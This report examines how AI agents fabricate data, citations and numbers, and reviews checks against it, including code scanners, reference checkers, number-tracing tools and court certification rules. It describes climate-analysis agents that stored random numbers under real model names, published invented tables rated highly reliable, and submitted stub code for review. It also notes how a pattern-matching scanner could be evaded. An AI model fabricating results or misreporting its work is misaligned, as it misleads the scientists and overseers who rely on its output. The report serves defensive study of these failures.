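Researchers at the Alfred Wegener Institute, a German polar research centre, build AI agents that analyse climate data. The agents download climate model output from an international archive, and these downloads sometimes fail. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four systems they developed and ran between 2023 and 2026.

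In two of the systems, agents responded to a failed download by generating random numbers and storing them under a name that belonged to real model output. Suppose an agent needs sea temperatures from the institute's own model and the archive doesn't respond. It writes a line of code that generates a few thousand random values and stores them as "awi_tos", the sort of name the real temperatures would have. The rest of the program then calculates averages and draws maps from these values as usual.

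An early version of the group's risk-analysis system published invented lookup tables and climate averages, rated them as highly reliable, and cited real datasets that they hadn't come from. This is harder to spot than random numbers, which are a fairly crude substitute and might look odd on a map. In another incident, every route to a cloud archive failed, the last at a payment page that no agent could get past. The agent invented the data, and a person noticed only when reading the final answer.

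The group now has two safeguards against this. The first is a program that reads the agent's code before it runs and blocks it if a variable named after a climate model gets its values from a random-number generator (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026, *CMIP-Forge*). The group had found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent physically meaningless code. The second safeguard is a ban on synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that can't reach its real source must report a failure and name what is missing.

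The code check has since caught agents in practice, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues. But it matches a pattern, so an agent that called its variable "data" or typed in plausible temperatures might get past it. The group's more general design therefore also looks for results that the agent has written directly into the code. Banning all random numbers would be simpler but too broad, because scientists use them legitimately, for instance to estimate a result's uncertainty.

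Some fallbacks are harmless. If the service that ranks results in the group's own literature search fails, users still get the same real papers, but in a cruder order.

To fail closed, a system must also detect that something has failed. In one incident, a software update broke the literature search, which then showed users "no relevant documents found". In another, a search for past disasters in a coastal city prone to storm surges returned none, because the source had not matched all its records to places. A reader could easily have concluded that the city was safe. The zeros in NORAD's line check were ambiguous in the same way.

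The main drawback of failing closed is unfinished work. A manager may get a report with a chart missing, and somebody has to find out why. It isn't clear how many fabrications the rules have prevented. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that their catalogue illustrates kinds of failure and can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

### Labelling data by the kind of evidence

Some of the 28 incidents involved real data that an agent used wrongly. One program took a climate model's future temperatures, subtracted a reanalysis of the past, and reported the difference as climate change. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a model. If the climate model always runs 1 degree too warm and predicts 2 degrees of warming, this subtraction gives 3 degrees. The correct method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past, which cancels its error. An outside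 reviewer caught the mistake.

Both datasets were accurate and met the usual standards, but the software did not distinguish between them because both were grids of temperatures. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that every dataset should have a machine-readable label for its "epistemic class", meaning the kind of evidence it is (a model's output, a reanalysis, a satellite estimate or a direct measurement). The label would come with a list of valid comparisons. Their sample label allows software to compare the overall spread of a model's sea temperatures with observations, but not to compare them year by year, because the model's 1998 is not meant to reproduce the weather of the real 1998.

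This is better than a label for AI-generated content because it specifies how a program may use the data. The four classes don't include synthetic or test data, but a fifth class for these would be easy to add, and software could be written not to treat anything in that class as an observation. This still wouldn't catch an agent that makes up temperatures halfway through a program, since the agent would choose the label.

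The labels would take a lot of expert work. For one archive, the group had to rewrite 1,768 terse descriptions of variables, experiments and models before agents could search them properly. For a fair test, Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the added information and counting the errors that nobody notices. They have not yet reported results from such a test.

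### Looking up references

A reference checker, much like the software behind the *Lancet* audit, first looks up the identifier and, if the result is inconclusive, searches catalogues of published work for the title.

Titles rarely match exactly, so the program needs a rule for what is close enough. İlter's second audit of 50 surveys counted the letters one would have to change, add or remove to turn one title into the other. It accepted titles that were at least 85 per cent similar, called those between 50 and 85 per cent a partial match, and rejected the rest. That rule alone would accept "Treatment of asthma in older adults" as a match for "Treatment of angina in older adults", because they differ by only four of 35 characters and are about 89 per cent similar. İlter therefore also required every important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the catalogue's title.

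The audit also kept "not found" separate from "not checked". A reference counted as not found only if every search had worked and none had produced anything similar. If a catalogue was unavailable, the program recorded that it could not check.

These precautions respond to errors in İlter's first audit, since withdrawn. Of the 939 citations it called phantoms, 652 led to the works that the surveys had cited, and another 208 matched nothing in the reference lists. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. Those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that the second audit found.

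The second program read the lists properly but couldn't identify most of the fabrications by itself. Only five of the 49 references it marked as likely fabrications were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the partial matches, because they resembled real papers. One cited a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine with its correct identifier, but the authors were invented and the title had "with GPT-4" added. Anyone who clicked the identifier would have found a real paper. İlter found the 13 fabrications only by reviewing 326 doubtful entries.

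Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found problems with 33, ranging from wrong authors to works that could not be traced. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
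| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

When a tool flagged a reference, it was right not much more than half the time at best, even though nearly a third of the references had something wrong with them. The sample was only three documents, and some of the tools were probably at a disadvantage. HalRef, for instance, is designed for papers in the layout of one family of conferences. Badalova and Mayr recommend using the tools only for a first screening, with a person checking everything the tools flag.

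### When almost every alarm is false

In the *Lancet* audit, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. At that rate, a checker that caught 95 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real ones would still raise mostly false alarms. Both percentages are assumptions, and the second is far better than any of the five tools managed.

In a batch of 24,000 references with one fabrication, this checker would flag about 240 real references and have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fabricated one. That is about 250 false alarms for each fabrication caught. An editor who spent two minutes on each flag would need more than eight hours to find one fabricated reference.

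The next table applies the same checker to 100,000 references at four different rates of fabrication.

| Where the references come from | Fabricated | Fabrications found | False alarms | False alarms per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | 4 | 4 | 1,000 | About 250 |
| İlter's 50 surveys | 144 | 137 | 999 | 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central | 270 | 257 | 997 | 4 |
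| A batch in which one in five is fabricated | 20,000 | 19,000 | 800 | 0.04 |

The checker performs equally well in every row, but a flagged reference is almost certainly real in the first row, for the *Lancet*, and almost certainly fabricated in the last, where there are about 24 true finds for each false alarm. A journal that already has reason to suspect a manuscript is closer to the last row, and so is a reporter who has found two invented studies in a government plan and is about to check the rest.

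The *Lancet* rate is probably too low, but a journal could have trouble even at the higher rates in the table. If the checker has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each real reference, a paper with 40 real references has a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one flag. A journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would turn away about a third of its honest authors.

Sending the flags to the authors would take less work. An author who has read the paper can usually supply a link or a copy in about a minute, and it is also useful for the editor to know if the author can't.

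### Tracing a number to its source

A draft can attach a real number to the wrong result, just as it can attach a real reference to the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication* compared 256 numbers in 18 of the agent-written submissions from Lee and colleagues' audit with the agents' own files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the submission described and 53 did not.

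Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample, the share was about four in five. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or the baseline's score as the proposed method's.

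The obvious automatic test is to search the project's files for each number in the draft. This test accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers, because a large project contains so many numbers that nearly any value appears somewhere. One agent's paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

The study's own checker therefore compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file. The score is:

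score = shared words / √(all words × claim words)

"All words" is the number of different words in the two contexts combined, and "claim words" is the number in the paper's context. Suppose a paper gives 0.83 as the "test accuracy" of the "proposed model", so its context has four words. If the file lists 0.83 under the same four words, the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If the file lists it under "baseline model test accuracy", the two contexts share three of five words, so the score is 3/√(5 × 4), or about 0.67.

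To guard against coincidence, the checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and every altered value scores lower. In a separate test with wrong numbers, the checker certified 18.9 per cent of them without this step and 1.3 per cent with it.

The threshold of 0.12 is low, and the baseline's 0.83 would pass easily if nothing nearby matched, so the checker can still confuse two results with similar labels. Even so, 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92 per cent) were correct. On submissions that the researchers had held back until they settled the checker's rules, it was right on 27 of 29.

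The drawback is that the checker certifies only about a quarter of the numbers in a paper. Of those it didn't certify, 57 per cent were traceable in one sample and 72 per cent in the other. In a report with 100 numbers, the checker might certify 23, of which about 21 would be right. About 44 to 55 of the other 77 would also be right, so a reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would usually be wrong.

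The researchers also gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95 per cent of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The two worked best together. In a set that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both accepted the same 52 claims, of which 51 were correct.

Neither method establishes that an experiment was sound. If an agent stores random numbers under the name of a real climate model and reports their average, the tracing checker may well certify the average, because it is in the right file under the right name. The check that blocks the random numbers therefore has to run before the tracing checker.

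Agents could avoid much of the misattribution by inserting numbers into the text directly from their results files instead of retyping them. References can have a similar safeguard. In one session at the Alfred Wegener Institute, 7 of the 21 identifiers an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. The group's software now compares every identifier in an agent's output with the sources the agent retrieved. This will sometimes reject a real paper that the model remembered correctly, but the agent can then look it up.

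### Approval and publication

Once a person has corrected a draft, the software should make it hard to save the uncorrected version by mistake, as happened with the London patient's summary. A safer design keeps the AI's draft outside the patient's record, and the approve button copies exactly what is on the screen into the record. In the imaginary practice with 1,000 letters a month, this would prevent a little over a quarter of the false summaries, because staff never noticed the errors in the rest.

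A publishing system can also refuse any document that still contains a placeholder, as GitHub's test for TODOCS does. This check takes almost no effort and would have stopped the research agent that never filled in its review. But it catches only text that looks unfinished, and an agent that can't submit work with a blank in it may invent something to fill the blank, which is worse. The form therefore has to accept "not available" as an answer. Kuznetsov and colleagues apply the same principle to estimates, writing that "unknown" must be a legal answer.

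A gate can check for missing work as well as missing text. One of the German group's agents downloaded the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it. The group's software now fails any run in which an agent has retrieved data three or more times without producing a statistic.

A second reader helps most by opening the sources. In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario case from 2025, the lawyer's written argument linked to the cases it cited. Sookman (2025) quotes the judge's account of following the links. One link opened an unrelated case about commercial real estate, and another led to a "page not found" message. The judge then searched CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, and couldn't find the cited cases there either.

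Anyone in the lawyer's office could have discovered the same thing in a couple of minutes by clicking the links, but apparently nobody there did.

Reviewers who can see the underlying work also do better at finding problems in research. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in studies. When it saw only the paper, it was right 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing if half the papers contained a flaw. When it also had the code and logs, it was right 82 per cent of the time.

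A review can't stop bad work, though, if the agent can ignore it. In the CMIP-Forge system, two language models from different companies review each analysis, and the software gives them the minimum, average and maximum of the data so that they don't have to rely on the agent's description. Pantiukhin and colleagues still found agents that gave in to mistaken criticism, revision requests that were never resolved, and agents that submitted stub code (a placeholder for a program) for review.

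### Signing for the citations

Courts have mostly relied on the filer's signature. Several local courts in Florida issued their own rules on AI. For example, the Seventh Judicial Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* required anyone who used generative AI to disclose it on the face of the document and certify that they had personally verified the contents.

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court replaced these with one statewide rule (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court document represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule also covers people without lawyers, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer impose their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

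The new clause on citations is stricter than the same rule's requirement that a document have good grounds, which applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly believed a nonexistent case was real would seem to have broken it anyway, although the judge could choose not to impose a penalty. The clause also doesn't mention AI, so a court can apply it without settling where a false citation came from, as in the Nebraska case.

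It is less clear what the rule requires beyond the existence of each cited case. The blog post *a positive step* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't address whether a cited case is relevant. "Accurately cited" could easily cover a false quotation, but judges will have to decide whether it covers a real case the signer has misdescribed.

Since 2024, Ontario has required each written argument to include a signed certificate stating that the signer "is satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited", as the law firm Cassels explains. The certificate was missing from the argument in *Ko v. Li*, according to Mondaq's *Lawyer escapes contempt consequences after using AI generated case law*. It was also missing in *RSR Road Surface Recycling v. Bonnechere Excavating*, where the lawyer admitted that he had not read some of the cases he cited. Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative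 AI in Canadian courts* reports that the judge found he had left the certificate out deliberately.

No lawyer signed the statement in either of these cases, which shows that nobody was enforcing the requirement when the documents arrived. The cases therefore don't show that signing is useless. A clerk could notice a missing statement in seconds without knowing any law.

Hull & Hull's *Real Authorities, Inaccurate Quotations* (2026) describes a third Ontario case, *Kapahi Real Estate v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto*, in which the cited cases were real but the quotations were wrong. A lawyer could perhaps have honestly certified that the cited cases were authentic.

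### Whether certificates reduce errors

There seems to be no good evidence on whether judges' orders on AI disclosure deter false citations. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* concludes that nobody can tell without better data. Published rulings are a biased sample because they don't record when a lawyer reads the certificate, checks the citations and deletes a fake one.

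In National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Ryan Walter is more confident that the rules don't work. Walter counts more than 1,500 American cases in three years, over 650 of them in 2026. But that total doesn't show what would have happened without the rules. If the number of filings written with AI had tripled while the number of those with hallucinated citations doubled, the error rate would have fallen by a third.

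Before the new rule, some Florida circuits had certificates and others didn't, so comparing them could still provide a better test. A simple comparison of Florida before and after June would prove little, because the rule took effect statewide on one day and, by Charlotin's count, the number of cases was already falling elsewhere.

The main objection to certificates is that they repeat duties lawyers already have. Walter cites Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, under which a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its claims have a basis in law. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) added that judges' orders on AI were inconsistent and too broad, and could discourage legitimate uses, including by people who can't afford a lawyer. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on AI and decided against it. But a federal court in North Carolina required a certificate that AI had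 not been used to prepare the brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

The objection seems right about lawyers. A lawyer who ignores the existing duty to check citations will probably ignore a second one. The objection is weaker for people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database and may never have heard of the duty. A certificate could alert them to it when it matters.

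Florida's rule may have given up this advantage. Under the local order, people who used AI had to add a sentence about verification to the document, so they had to read that sentence. The new duty applies automatically to every signature, so someone who hasn't looked up rule 2.515 may never see it. A line above the signature box on the court's standard forms would fix this without bringing back the patchwork.

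### Checking when the document arrives

Walter's alternative is to require anyone filing a document to attach a copy of each case it cites. The court's software would compare the citations with the attachments and reject the filing if any attachment was missing. Walter argues that an invented case could never pass, because it has no text to attach.

The lawyers in *Mata* sent the judge excerpts written by ChatGPT, which suggests that a copy of a judgment isn't enough to show that the case is real. A language model can produce a convincing judgment in seconds, so the copy has to come from a source that the person filing doesn't control. A National Law Review article proposes linking every citation to an authoritative source. Links alone do little, as *Ko v. Li* showed, but software could follow each one and compare the name of the case it finds with the name in the document.

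In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested a more ambitious check. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. An agent running GPT-5 then searched legal databases and the web for each citation.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
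| The citation leads to a case with another name | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, such as a volume number given as 216 instead of 276. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on page numbers to the free databases, which often omit the official page numbers. A better model wouldn't fix that, but the other figures probably understate what a court could do now, because GPT-5 is well behind the best current models.

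These figures show how many errors the agent caught but not how many sound citations it wrongly flagged, and a court would need to know both. The risk of wrongly flagging a real case as nonexistent is small if the database is complete. The risk is greater when the agent judges whether a case supports a point, because two competent lawyers may disagree about that.

Someone could also lose their case if the software wrongly rejects a document on the day it is due. People without lawyers would be most at risk, because they are least likely to know how to fix the problem. The court could instead accept the document as on time, send the person a list of the citations it couldn't find, and allow a few days to supply or remove them before a judge reads the document.
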